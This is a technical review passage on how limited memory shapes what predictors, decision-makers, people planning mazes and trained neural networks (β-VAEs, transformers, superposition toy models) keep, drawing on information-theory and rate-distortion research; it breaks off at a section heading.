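Predicting the chaotic map takes fewer predictive states than the world has hidden values, but predicting other processes can take more. The standard example is the simple nonunifilar source, which has two hidden states, A and B, and in which a fair coin flip determines each step.

- In A, the source always emits a 0. The coin decides whether it stays in A or moves to B.
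- In B, the source either emits a 0 and stays, or emits a 1 and returns to A.

"Nonunifilar" means that the current hidden state and the emitted symbol don't determine the next hidden state. For example, when the source emits a 0 from state A, it may stay in A or move to B.

An observer who sees a 1 knows that the source is now in A, so everything before that 1 is irrelevant to predicting what comes next. The observer then needs to track only n, the number of 0s since that 1. The source may have stayed in A throughout, or it may have moved to B on any one of the n steps. These n + 1 histories are equally likely, each with probability (½)ⁿ, so the probability that the source is still in A is 1/(n + 1). The source emits a 1 only from B, and does so half the time, so the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is n/(2(n + 1)).

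| 0s since the last 1 | Share of the time | Belief in A | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 18.8% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 1/5 | 2/5 |

The table has infinitely many rows, and each gives a different forecast. In *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) prove that each count is a separate predictive state, so a source with two hidden states has infinitely many predictive states. This is typical of nonunifilar sources. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) notes that predicting a finite source of this kind requires infinitely many predictive states.

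Here each predictive state corresponds to one belief state, which assigns A a probability of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. *Functional Thermodynamics of Maxwellian Ratchets* (2020) gives the general rule that the beliefs an observer keeps returning to in the long run, reduced to a minimal set, are exactly the predictive states. A lossless predictor of this source therefore tracks the evidence about A and B, and its states are not A and B themselves.

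The formulas of Marzen and Crutchfield show how much memory this takes. The hidden state has an entropy of 1 bit, while the predictive states have a statistical complexity of 2.71 bits and yield an excess entropy of just 0.147 bits. *Infinite Excess Entropy Processes with Countable-State Generators* (2011) notes that the excess entropy can't exceed the entropy of the generator's hidden states, but that this limit doesn't apply to the memory a predictor needs. Remembering the hidden state would take far less memory, but the observer can't see it. Even a perfect record of the past gives the observer only 0.36 of the 1 bit needed to tell A from B.

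Without memory, a predictor's uncertainty about the next symbol is 0.81 bits. An ideal observer reduces it to 0.68 bits, and knowing the hidden state would reduce it to 0.5 bits. No predictor that sees only the symbols can achieve this last reduction, whatever its capacity.

Still and Crutchfield compressed five past symbols from this source to forecast the next two. With windows of that length, there are six predictive states, one for each count from 0 to 4 and one for any higher count.

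| States in the model | Rate (bits) | Predictable information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

The predictor merges long runs of 0s first because they lead to nearly the same forecast. In the three-state model, two states represent the two most distinctive forecasts and the third pools the rest. A predictor can thus shrink from infinitely many states to three and still predict almost as well.

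The two-state model is the one most likely to mislead an investigator, because it has as many states as the source has hidden states. Its rate of 0.81 bits is the entropy of a 25/75 split, which results from recording only whether the last symbol was a 1 or a 0. The loss for that split over the entire future is also 9%. The model's two states are merged rows of the infinite table, and they carry only 0.31 bits about the hidden state. If the last symbol was a 1, the source is in A, but if it was a 0, the source is in A a third of the time and in B two thirds of the time. Someone who took the model's states for the mechanism would also infer the wrong source. With windows of a single symbol, as Marzen and Crutchfield note in their paper on compression, the implied source is a version of the Golden Mean Process, in which nothing before the last symbol matters.

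A predictor with limited data can be forced to merge the same states as one with limited memory. Estimates from a short sequence overstate how much information extra states capture, so Still and colleagues subtract a correction. For binary symbols and forecasts two steps ahead, each added state has to capture more than about 2.16/M bits to be worth keeping, where M is the number of observations. By this rule, the losses in the table justify a second state almost at once, a third after roughly 200 observations and a fourth only after about 1,000. These figures are rough because the correction assumes a large M.

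More data and more memory would still not reveal the mechanism. Let p be the chance of staying in A at each step and q the chance of staying in B, which were both ½ above. The gap between two 1s is the time spent in A plus the time spent in B, and the sum doesn't depend on which wait comes first. Swapping p and q therefore leaves Marzen and Crutchfield's formula for the gaps unchanged. A source with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 produces sequences with the same statistics as one with p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, so both have the same predictive states, lossless or lossy. But if someone set the hidden state to B, the next symbol would be a 1 with probability 90% in the first source and 10% in the second.

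## How do the stakes of decisions change what is kept, and do people behave this way?

The information bottleneck values a bit about one future event as highly as a bit about any other, whatever is at stake. To make the stakes count, we can go back to rate-distortion theory and use regret, or lost reward, as the distortion. If Q(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, the regret of that action is

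d(s,a) = [highest Q available in s] − Q(s,a).

The action now serves as the compressed version of the state, and the rate is I(S;A), the mutual information between states and actions.

### Four states and two actions

Suppose an agent faces four equally likely states. Action A succeeds in the first three and action B in the fourth. A success pays 1 and a failure pays nothing. Identifying the state takes 2 bits, but acting perfectly takes fewer, because the right action is A three quarters of the time:

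I(S;A) = ¾ × log₂(4/3) + ¼ × log₂ 4 = 0.81 bits.

The other 1.19 bits would tell the first three states apart, which makes no difference to the reward.

With no bits, the agent has to behave the same way in every state. Always playing A earns 0.75 on average and always playing B earns 0.25, so the best agent always plays A. If a success in the fourth state earns 10, always playing A still earns 0.75, but always playing B earns 10/4 = 2.5. The best agent then always plays B, although B is wrong in three of the four states.

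For budgets in between, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, give the form of the best policy, a policy being a rule for how likely each action is in each state:

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) × exp(βQ(s,a)).

P(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall, and β sets the weight of reward relative to information. This is the first step of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, with reward in place of negative distortion. The approach is called policy compression. When β is small, P(a) dominates and the agent mostly repeats its most common actions, whatever the state.

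| Budget | Every success pays 1 | Success in the fourth state pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | Always A (earns 0.75) | Always B (earns 2.5) |
| 0.34 bits | B in 67.5% of cases in the fourth state and 2.5% in the others (earns 0.90) | B in 99.9% of cases in the fourth state and 29% in the others (earns 3.03) |
| 0.81 bits | Always right (earns 1) | Always right (earns 3.25) |

At 0.34 bits, the agent with unequal rewards makes mistakes 22% of the time, compared with 10% for the agent with equal rewards, but almost none of its mistakes are in the state that matters most. Higher stakes also justify using more information. When every success earns 1, the agent should ignore the state altogether if each bit of information reduces its reward by more than about 0.63 units. When success in the fourth state earns 10, that limit rises to about 2.6.

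How often a state occurs also affects what the agent keeps, because the agent minimises average regret. Taylor-Davies and Quillien simulated a similar effect for prediction in *An information bottleneck view of social stereotype use*. Their observer predicts people's choices of fruit from 15 earlier choices and a group label. When its capacity is moderately low, it relies mainly on the label if members of a group have similar tastes. If it rarely meets one of two equally varied groups, it underestimates how much that group's members differ. The study had no human participants, so it shows only that limited capacity could produce such biases.

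### Learning something simpler than the best action

The agent in the table already knows the reward for each action, but a learner also needs information to find this out. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, point out that in a rich environment the best policy can require more bits than any learner could gather. They give the example of learning to play Go optimally using only a mobile phone's hardware. They propose that a learner should pick a different learning target, a function of the environment that takes fewer bits to learn and loses only a little reward.

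*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that chooses such a target for itself. It repeats four steps.

1. It assigns a probability to each possible environment, given the rewards so far.
2. It computes the rule from environments to actions that uses the least information while keeping the expected distortion, here the squared regret, below a tolerance D.
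3. It draws one environment at random from its beliefs and takes the action that the rule prescribes there.
4. It observes the reward, updates its beliefs and recomputes the target.

With D = 0, the learner always aims for the best action. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the learner chooses each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best.

Arumugam and colleagues prove a limit on the total regret over T rounds, for average rewards between 0 and 1:

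total regret ≤ √(½ × number of actions × T × R) + T × √D,

where R is the information in the initial target, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The first term is the price of learning and the second is the price of aiming low. Take ten actions, each equally likely to be the best. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that aims for the best action has a limit of 107. A target with half the information reduces the first term to 76, so it improves the guarantee only if √D is below 0.031. Over 100,000 rounds, √D would have to be below 0.0031. By this measure, the longer a learner expects to use what it learns, the less it should simplify.

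In one simulation, the agent chose among three options with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1, all uncertain. As the penalty for using information increased, the agent first gave up the worst option and then the middle one. At extreme penalties, its choices became random. Random choice can't be optimal here, because always taking the third option also uses no information and has a higher expected reward. The algorithm starts from random choice and moves away from it very slowly when the penalty is that high, so it had probably not converged.

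### Models that give the same values

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of how its actions change the world, and it can simplify the model too. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build on a definition by Christopher Grimm and colleagues. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of ways to value states, if for every combination they give the same result for

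reward now + expected value of the next state.

Suppose tomorrow has a 50% chance of being calm, a 30% chance of being drizzly and a 20% chance of being stormy. For a fishing crew, a calm or drizzly day is worth 1 and a stormy day is worth 0. A simpler model leaves out drizzle and puts calm at 80% and storms at 20%. Tomorrow's expected value is 0.8 either way, so the crew loses nothing by planning with the simpler model. But the model is a terrible forecast, since it rules out drizzle, which has a 30% chance. And a researcher who found a feature for "calm" in it would have found one that combines calm and drizzly weather.

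The two models are equivalent only while the values stay the same. If the crew also wants to dry its nets, so that drizzly days are worth only 0.5, the true model gives 0.65 and the simpler one still gives 0.8. Grimm and colleagues proved that if the sets include all policies and all ways of valuing states, no other model is equivalent to the true one.

Arumugam and Van Roy turn this into a distortion by taking the largest squared difference between the two models' results. A learner can then look for the model that needs the fewest bits while keeping the distortion within a tolerance. They describe an environment with many sub-problems, whose maximum rewards are 1, ½, ⅓, and so on. Their method would learn the first few and ignore the rest, while a standard learner would keep trying to learn them all. How much the method can safely ignore depends on how fast the stakes fall. In this example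 they fall slowly, so with 1,000 sub-problems the first ten account for only 39% of the total possible reward.

### When one task crowds out another

An agent with several tasks has to divide its limited information capacity among them. *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, by Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, starts with an agent on a line with two rewards. If both are to its right, the agent can collect them by always moving right, without any information about its position. If they are on opposite sides, it has to change direction, which takes 1 bit. An agent that can only move one way must then give up one of the rewards.

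In a simulation, an agent started in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and a goal appeared in one of two places. When the agent's capacity was too low for both goals, it specialised in one only if that goal was easier to exploit, for example because it was closer. Otherwise it moved towards each goal half the time. Goals at opposite edges, which share no useful moves, took only about 1 bit to handle almost perfectly, but performance collapsed below that. Goals in neighbouring corners took more bits to handle perfectly, but the agent did better with them at low capacity because some of the same moves help with both. An agent that must do well at many dissimilar tasks can therefore discard much less information.

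Some of the hedging comes from the distortion measure that Turner and colleagues chose, which scores a compressed policy by how closely it imitates the best policy, not by how much reward it loses. In the four-state example with no bits, the best imitator plays A 75% of the time and B 25%. If every success is worth 1, its average reward is 0.625, compared with 0.75 for always playing A. If success in the fourth state is worth 10, the imitator still plays the same mix and averages 1.19, while always playing B would average 2.5.

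Turner and colleagues do prove that good imitation limits the loss of reward:

loss ≤ √D / (√2 × (1 − γ)²),

where D is the imitation error in nats and γ is the weight on each next step's reward relative to the current one. But if γ is 0.9 and rewards are at most 1, no policy can lose more than 10, and the formula exceeds 10 as soon as D passes 0.02. It therefore says little about agents that are very short of capacity, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

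### What people keep of a maze

Psychologists call behaviour resource-rational if it is the best possible once one counts the costs of memory and thought. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether human planning fits this description. In their theory, value-guided construal, people plan with a simplified version of the task that includes only some of its causes and effects. They call this version a construal. In their mazes, the causes and effects are obstacles that block movement, and

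value of a construal = what its plan earns in the real maze − number of obstacles included.

Each step in the maze carries a penalty of 1, and so does each obstacle in the construal, so an obstacle is worth including only if planning without it would add more than one step on average.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes with seven obstacles per maze. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The average rating rose by 13% of the scale for each standard deviation increase in the theory's prediction for an obstacle. Ho and colleagues also divided the 84 obstacles into high and low groups, once by prediction and once by rating, and the two divisions agreed well (w = 0.52, by convention a large effect). Another 162 people had to plan before moving because the obstacles disappeared at the first step. Their average rating rose by 12% of the scale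 for each standard deviation.

Another 156 people solved mazes in which some obstacles mattered for planning but lay far from the best route. Half then had to pick which of two obstacles had been in the maze, and the theory also predicted their accuracy.

People might remember an obstacle just because they looked at it or moved past it. Ho and colleagues therefore showed the same maze patterns to new participants who were only watching for a red dot, and had others follow a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. Controlling for these groups' answers lowered the theory's coefficient for recall accuracy only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58, but lowered the one for awareness ratings from 0.175 to 0.054. Planning affected what people remembered, but most of its apparent effect on awareness overlaps with the effects of seeing the maze and moving through it without planning.

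The theory also held up against ten rival predictors, including distance from the route and the by-products of common search algorithms. In a model that combined all of them, removing value-guided construal caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit on each of nine measures.

### Where people depart from the theory

Human attention seems to work in patches, whereas the theory treats each obstacle as a separate item that people can keep or drop. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the first two of these experiments and ran a new one, in which 35 people kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while planning. They predicted people's awareness of each obstacle from their awareness of the others, ranked by distance from it. In the data from the 161 people, the coefficients were 0.26 and 0.29 for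 the two nearest obstacles and −0.13 for each of the two farthest. The pattern remained after they removed the part of the ratings that value-guided construal predicts. People therefore tend to represent an irrelevant obstacle if it lies next to a relevant one, although under the theory they should drop it.

To account for this, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues averaged the theory's prediction for each obstacle with the mean prediction for its neighbours within three squares. For example, an obstacle with a 10% chance of inclusion rises to 50% if its only neighbour has a 90% chance. This "spotlight" version fitted all three data sets better, by 85, 203 and 71 points on a standard measure of fit, where a difference of 10 counts as strong. In the new experiment, the advantage came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. When the relevant obstacles were all on one side, the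 original theory fitted better by 42 points.

The departures don't seem to have hurt performance. In the new experiment, people solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds and without long detours, and they were faster on trials where their awareness differed more from the theory's optimum. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that features of the mazes, such as having everything relevant on one side, may affect both speed and awareness. Ignoring an obstacle right beside a relevant one may also take more effort than keeping it, which the theory doesn't account for.

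A more basic problem is how anyone could find the best construal. Seven obstacles allow 2⁷ = 128 construals, and scoring each one means testing its plan in the full maze. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that this takes more work than planning with every obstacle. Ho and colleagues had said that their calculation describes the ideal result, not how people reach it. Chen and colleagues propose a process in which a person imagines moving along a route, looks just ahead of the imagined position, and adds an obstacle to the construal only when it is about to get in the way. Obstacles that haven't mattered for a while fade from memory.

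In two of the earlier experiments, people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with what they uncovered at 0.88 and 0.95, against 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. The two theories predicted memory after planning almost equally well (0.95 and 0.93). They were also close (0.87 and 0.82) in a new task, in which 220 people predicted where a ball would land after falling through obstacles.

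Chen and colleagues then designed scenes in which the two theories make opposite predictions. Some obstacles would change the outcome greatly, but the ball hits them only about half the time. Others are almost always in the ball's path but make no difference to which of five buckets it lands in. Under value-guided construal, people should keep the first kind and drop the second. People remembered the second kind better. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with their memory at 0.84, and those of value-guided construal at −0.65.

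This result bears on whether a representation picks out causes. Removing an obstacle that people remembered well would not change which bucket the ball landed in, but removing one they remembered less well could. Their memory followed what the imagined ball touched, and was a poor guide to what someone could change to alter the outcome.

### What people will pay for a bit

The studies with mazes and falling balls test which details people keep, while Liu and colleagues tested how much information people use. In their four experiments, participants saw an image and pressed a key. Each image had one best key, so I(S;A) measures how much people's responses depended on the image.

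The theory predicts that people should use more bits when there is a longer wait between trials. Suppose an agent can answer in half a second and be right 50% of the time, or take a full second and be right 70% of the time. With no wait, the quick answer earns 1 reward per second and the careful one 0.7. With a two-second wait, the careful answer earns more, 0.23 per second compared with 0.20. The theory also predicts more bits when there are more images to tell apart and when the rewards for correct answers are larger.

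| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Advantage of the quadratic over the linear cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | Wait of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | 28 |
| 2 | 99 | 2, 4 or 6 images | 37 |
| 3 | 153 | 2, 6 or 7 images | 34 |
| 4 | 119 | Top reward of 0.025 or 2.5 cents | 127 |

The results of all four experiments went in the direction that Liu and colleagues had predicted and registered beforehand. The effects are probably modest, since pilot studies for three of the experiments had suggested differences of 0.30 to 0.46 standard deviations. People earned close to the maximum possible for the number of bits they used, but they would have earned more by using more bits, even allowing for the time that thinking takes.

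Liu and colleagues conclude that using information also takes mental effort. They compared a model that leaves out this effort, one in which each bit takes the same effort, and a quadratic one in which each further bit takes more than the last. The quadratic model predicted held-out data best in every experiment (the last column gives its lead in log-likelihood), and the model without mental effort did far worse than both. If effort does rise this way, people who do badly on a demanding memory task may have room for more information but find it too much effort to use. That would make it hard to measure human capacity in bits from behaviour alone.

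### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

Critics can object that a theory with so much freedom explains nothing. If behaviour doesn't match the optimum, a theorist can change the cost of information or the presumed goal until it does. For policy compression, the objection is easy to prove. Take any behaviour π(a|s) in which every action has some chance in every state, and set

Q(s,a) = (1/β) × ln[π(a|s)/P(a)].

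Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives π(a|s) back, so every such behaviour is optimal for some set of rewards. We also can't tell from behaviour whether the stakes are high or the penalty on information is low, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged.

Suppose that, in the four-state example, someone plays A 60% of the time in the first three states and B 80% of the time in the fourth. This is optimal if a success in the fourth state is worth 3.4 times as much as a success in any of the others. If every success pays the same, it's bad play, because the person is right 65% of the time and would be right 75% of the time by ignoring the state and always playing A. So the theory can be wrong about this person if the theorist fixes the payoffs before seeing the behaviour.

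The human studies meet this standard to different degrees. Ho and colleagues registered their predictions and fixed their model's parameter in advance, and the predictions largely held. Chen and colleagues ran a harder test in their second falling-ball experiment, keeping every parameter from the first and choosing scenes where the theories make different predictions. Value-guided construal failed that test, so at least this version of resource-rationality doesn't fit everything. The spotlight model was easier to fit to the data, because da Silva Castanheira and colleagues set its width at three squares after seeing that the two nearest neighbours mattered.

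Liu and colleagues registered the direction of their effects but chose the cost models afterwards. Their fourth experiment also needed an extra assumption. In its low-reward condition, a perfect score earned less than a tenth of a cent more than getting everything wrong, so a rational agent with any mental cost should have ignored the images, but people didn't. To account for this, Liu and colleagues assumed that a correct answer felt worth 75% as much as in the high-reward condition. People may well enjoy being right, but the experiment didn't measure that number independently.

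When a resource-rational model fails to predict behaviour, the failure counts only against the penalties it assumed for memory and computation, and a theorist can always propose others. Chen and colleagues compared planning methods on 40 random mazes while varying the penalties for remembering an obstacle and for computation. Their own method performed best under most penalties. Value-guided construal performed best only when computation had no penalty and memory had a small one, and planning with every obstacle performed best when the penalty was large for computation and small for memory. Each of these methods is resource-rational under some penalties, so calling a method resource-rational is informative only if researchers measure the penalties, or at least fix them, before looking at the behaviour.

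## What do trained neural networks keep when their room is limited?

Researchers can set a neural network's memory limit before training, whereas in experiments with people they have to infer the limit from behaviour. If they also generate the training data, they know which hidden variables produced it and can look inside the network to see which ones it kept.

### Two corridors and a few bits

D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025), in *The geometry of efficient codes*, ran such an experiment with black and white images of 13 by 13 pixels. A horizontal line divides each image in two. Each half contains a "corridor", a vertical white line at one of 13 positions with random white pixels around it. The latents are the two corridor positions, which vary independently. If all 169 combinations are equally common, identifying the one in an image takes log₂ 169 ≈ 7.4 bits.

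The network, called a β-VAE, has an encoder that turns the image into a code of five numbers, or channels, and a decoder that redraws the image from them. For each channel the encoder outputs a bell curve, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. If the curve were the same for every image, the draw would say nothing about the image. Training minimises

reconstruction error + γ × |KL − C|.

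KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the encoder's curves from a fixed reference curve, C is the permitted capacity, and γ sets the penalty for missing it. On average, KL is at least as large as the mutual information between image and code, so C acts as a ceiling on the rate. D’Amato and colleagues raised C gradually during training to a target of 0.3, 1, 3, 6 or 10 nats, which is 0.43 to 14.4 bits. (Their methods section gives the lowest target as 0.1.)

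At 10 nats the network used only two of its five channels, one for each corridor. Changing one channel moved one corridor and left the other in place. Each active channel was a feature that matched one latent, even though the network was not given the number of latents.

At 0.3 nats the network still used two channels, but each took only about two values. The images gathered around four prototypes, with each corridor near position 2 or position 10, so the code hardly distinguished a corridor at position 0 from one at position 4. Reverse water-filling gives equal shares of the capacity to latents that vary equally, and the network similarly kept a coarse version of both positions instead of a fine version of one. If the 0.3-nat ceiling applies to the whole code, as in the formula, the random draws for different prototypes must often overlap, because identifying one of four equally likely clusters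 takes 1.39 nats.

### Rare images

D'Amato and colleagues then changed the training data so that the lower corridor was at positions 0 to 6 ten times as often as at positions 7 to 12. With 0.3 nats, the channel for the lower corridor varied only within positions 0 to 6. When the network received an image with the lower corridor on the right, it redrew that corridor at position 3, the middle of the common range, but still tracked the upper corridor.

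The rare images make up less than a tenth of the data, so ignoring them adds little to the average error. But a researcher who tested this network only on common images would find a feature that tracks the lower corridor's position well, and might not notice that it fails on the right half of the image.

When frequencies were unequal, the network used four channels for the same two latents, even at 10 nats. Two channels encoded the corridors' rough positions, and the other two added finer detail. When images with aligned corridors were ten times as common as the rest, the network again used more than two channels at high capacity, and it placed the aligned images further apart. The number of active channels therefore matched the number of latents only for the balanced data.

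### Adding a task

In a second set of experiments, D’Amato and colleagues also fed the network's code to a classifier and trained the two together. One task was to determine whether the upper corridor was to the left of the lower one or level with it.

With 10 nats, the network's two axes turned by 45 degrees. One channel followed the difference between the two positions, which answers the question, and the other followed their sum, which helps redraw the image. With 0.3 nats, only the difference was left, and the images fell into two clusters, one for each answer. This feature is useful and easy to interpret, but it matches neither of the latents that generated the images, and neither position can be recovered from it.

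Another task was to detect aligned corridors. A linear classifier can't detect alignment from the two positions, so at 10 nats the network added a nearly binary channel for alignment alongside three channels for the positions. At 0.3 nats it kept only the alignment channel. If all positions are equally common, 13 images in 169 are aligned, and the answer contains 0.27 nats of information, just under the 0.3-nat limit.

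At 0.3 nats, the network kept only part of the information that harder tasks required. When the task was to sort the images into 25 classes, it encoded nine of them and merged the other 16 into one. The class label contains about 3.2 nats, but of the five capacities, only 10 nats gave a score of 0.8 (out of 1) on this task. The network was also using capacity to redraw the images, so we can't infer from this how efficiently it encoded the classes. A network trained on four tasks at once learned only two of them at 0.3 nats.

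These networks lost detail in three ways, which D'Amato and colleagues call prototypization (merging into prototypes), specialization (neglecting rare cases) and orthogonalization (separating the classes a task distinguishes). We would expect all three from rate-distortion theory, but the evidence comes from one artificial data set with two latents. D'Amato and colleagues also trained each type of network only once at each capacity, so details such as which nine classes remained could be due to chance.

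### The shape of a belief

A transformer's internal state has a fixed number of dimensions. Researchers cannot directly set how many bits it keeps, but they can measure how many of those dimensions it uses, as Shai and colleagues did in their experiment with five hidden parts.

The predictions start from the beliefs of an ideal observer. For a process with three hidden states, each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the centre represents complete ignorance. Each possible past leads the observer to a belief, and the points for all these beliefs form a pattern, often a fractal, called the belief geometry. Pasts that lead to similar forecasts have points that are close together.

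Three of the five parts were processes of this kind, and each emitted one of three symbols per step. The other two cannot be described with finitely many hidden states, but a predictor's beliefs about them also vary in two dimensions, and each emitted one of four symbols. The five symbols were combined into a single token, one of 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. The transformer saw only the token's number, with no indication that it stood for five separate symbols.

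An ideal observer of two hidden switches could store its beliefs in two ways. A joint representation gives a probability to each of the four combinations, which takes three numbers because the probabilities sum to one. A factored representation gives only the probability that each switch is on, which takes two numbers. If the switches are independent given the past, the joint probabilities are products of the separate ones, and factoring loses nothing. But if the observer knows only that the switches are in the same position, the factored representation gives each switch a 50% chance of being on, as it would if the observer knew nothing, so factoring loses one bit of information.

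With five parts, the joint representation has 242 dimensions and the factored one has 10. Shai and colleagues found by linear regression that the trained transformer held the beliefs about all five parts. This couldn't settle which representation it used, since both contain those beliefs. They then counted the dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the network's internal state. This count should be 10 for the factored representation and 135 for the joint one. It was about 100 before training and 11 afterwards.

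A network with 480 dimensions, enough for the full joint representation, also used the factored one, so a lack of room doesn't explain the factoring. The parts also don't have to be fully independent. In another experiment, each part's behaviour depended on symbols that earlier parts had emitted, and the network again used about 10 dimensions. The observed token reveals those symbols, so the parts are still independent given that token.

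### Varying one part at a time

To find out where in the network each belief was stored, Shai and colleagues used a "vary-one" analysis:

1. Fix the symbol sequences of four parts, and generate many sequences for the fifth.
2. Record the network's internal state for each, and subtract the average, which removes whatever the four fixed parts contribute.
3. Repeat with other fixed sequences, pool the results, and find the directions in which the state varies most. These span the fifth part's subspace.
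4. Do the same for each of the other parts, and compare the five subspaces.

If the subspaces don't share directions, their dimensions should add up to their combined dimension. After training, the sum was 14 and the combined dimension was 12, so the subspaces shared a little. This count can't show that they are at right angles, since two lines at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. A separate measure tests for that using overlap, which is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Overlap fell sharply during training for all ten pairs of parts, but only for the two main directions of each part, which are also the two dimensions that each belief needs.

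The analysis requires holding all the other latents fixed, so the experimenter must control the process that generates the data. It also fails when the parts depend on one another. In that case, Shai and colleagues had to identify the subspaces by regression, which can be accurate even when the subspaces aren't separate.

Simpler recurrent networks gave similar but less clear results. One with 32 dimensions matched the factored prediction of using 10, and one with 64 used about 16. Another had 256 dimensions, enough for the joint representation, but still came closer to the factored one.

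Some of the preference for factoring may come from how a transformer produces its output. The last step computes a score for each token that acts as a log probability. When the parts are independent, the log probability of a token is a sum of five terms, one for each part. These terms vary in at most 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 dimensions, so an accurate predictor needs no more than 12 dimensions just before the output, where Shai and colleagues took most of their measurements. However, they also found factored structure at the very start of the network, in the vectors that represent the tokens.

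The experiment also can't show whether transformers store more than they need to predict the next symbol. In these processes, the belief about each part corresponds one-to-one to the forecast for that part's next symbol, so a network trained to predict the next token needs the whole belief. In general, such a network may not need all of it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* points out that a transformer can look up earlier tokens whenever it needs them, so next-token training alone doesn't force it to summarise the past at every step.

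### When factoring loses information

Shai and colleagues next made the factored representation inaccurate by swapping the true token for a random one with probability ε. Because the observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, its beliefs about the different parts depend on one another.

For example, suppose two switches are each independently on or off with equal probability, and a display shows both positions correctly half the time and a random combination otherwise. If the display shows "on, on", the probability that both switches are on is 62.5%, and each of the other three combinations has probability 12.5%. Each switch on its own has a 75% probability of being on. A factored representation multiplies these separate probabilities, which gives 56% for both on and 6% for both off, half the correct 12.5%. The display's errors on the two switches are correlated, because an error on either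 one means the whole display was random. The factored representation loses this correlation, which amounts to 0.07 bits here.

At every noise level tested, from 0.1% to 50%, the transformers first moved to a representation with about 10 dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. With noise up to 5%, they then stayed close to the factored form. From 10% upwards, they slowly added dimensions and recovered some of the information they had been losing. Even at 50% noise, the final pattern was more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

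Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factoring, because the networks learned factored representations even when these made their predictions worse. But the separate beliefs provide most of the achievable accuracy, so the networks may learn them first because training picks up the largest improvements first. On either explanation, what the network keeps depends on when training stops. An investigator who examined one of these networks early in training would find five separate features and no sign of the connections between them, although the same network might represent some of those connections later.

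### More features than dimensions

A network can't hold more features than it has dimensions if each feature gets its own direction at right angles to the rest. When there are more features than dimensions, the network has to drop some or let them overlap. Overlapping storage is called superposition, and the standard demonstration is a toy model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. In this literature, "feature" also means the input quantity that a direction stands for.

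The toy model squeezes a long list of feature values f into a shorter list h and then tries to restore it:

h = W f, restored f = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

The matrix W assigns each feature a direction, b is a list of adjustable constants, and the maximum replaces negative results with zero. Most features are zero most of the time.

Suppose there are two features and one dimension, and b is zero. The network can give the first feature the direction +1 and the second −1. If only the first is active, with value 0.6, then h = 0.6. The first output is 0.6 and the second is max(0, −0.6) = 0, so both are right. If both are active, with values 0.6 and 0.5, then h = 0.1 and the outputs are 0.1 and 0, so both are badly wrong.

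Whether overlap is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the other, with a value drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Dropping one feature gives an average squared error of p/3, while storing both with overlap gives p²/3. If p is 5%, the error from overlap is one twentieth as large. If both features are always active, the two errors are equal. Without the step that removes negative values, the features would interfere even when only one was active.

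Under reverse water-filling, latents with small variances got no bits, but those latents were always active. Sparse features can share dimensions because they are rarely active at the same time.

### When a network stops dropping features

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the same toy model with 10,000 features, an average of 50 of which were active at a time. They made all features equally important and equally frequent, and varied the width (the number of dimensions).

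Narrow networks represented some features with vectors of similar length and the rest with vectors of almost zero length. As width increased, the networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them. Every network represented more features than it had dimensions, so even those that dropped some features used superposition for the rest.

The critical width comes from the same trade-off as in the two-feature example. The cost of dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width, while the interference from storing it shrinks as the width grows. Guo and colleagues find that the two balance at a width proportional to

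E × log(n/E),

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. Going from 50 to 100 active features out of 10,000 raises the critical width by about 74%.

Below the critical width, the error falls slowly as width increases, because most of it comes from dropped features. Well above the critical width, doubling the width halves the error. With 50 active features, a network that dropped every feature would have an average squared error of about 0.0067 per feature. The formula for wide networks gives about 0.0009 at a width of 1,000.

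When some features were more frequent than others, the networks gave the most frequent ones more space and represented the rarest ones last, which is consistent with the neglect of rare corridor images. When all features were alike, the data could not determine which ones a narrow network dropped, so two networks trained on the same data could keep different features and predict equally well.

### The choice of error

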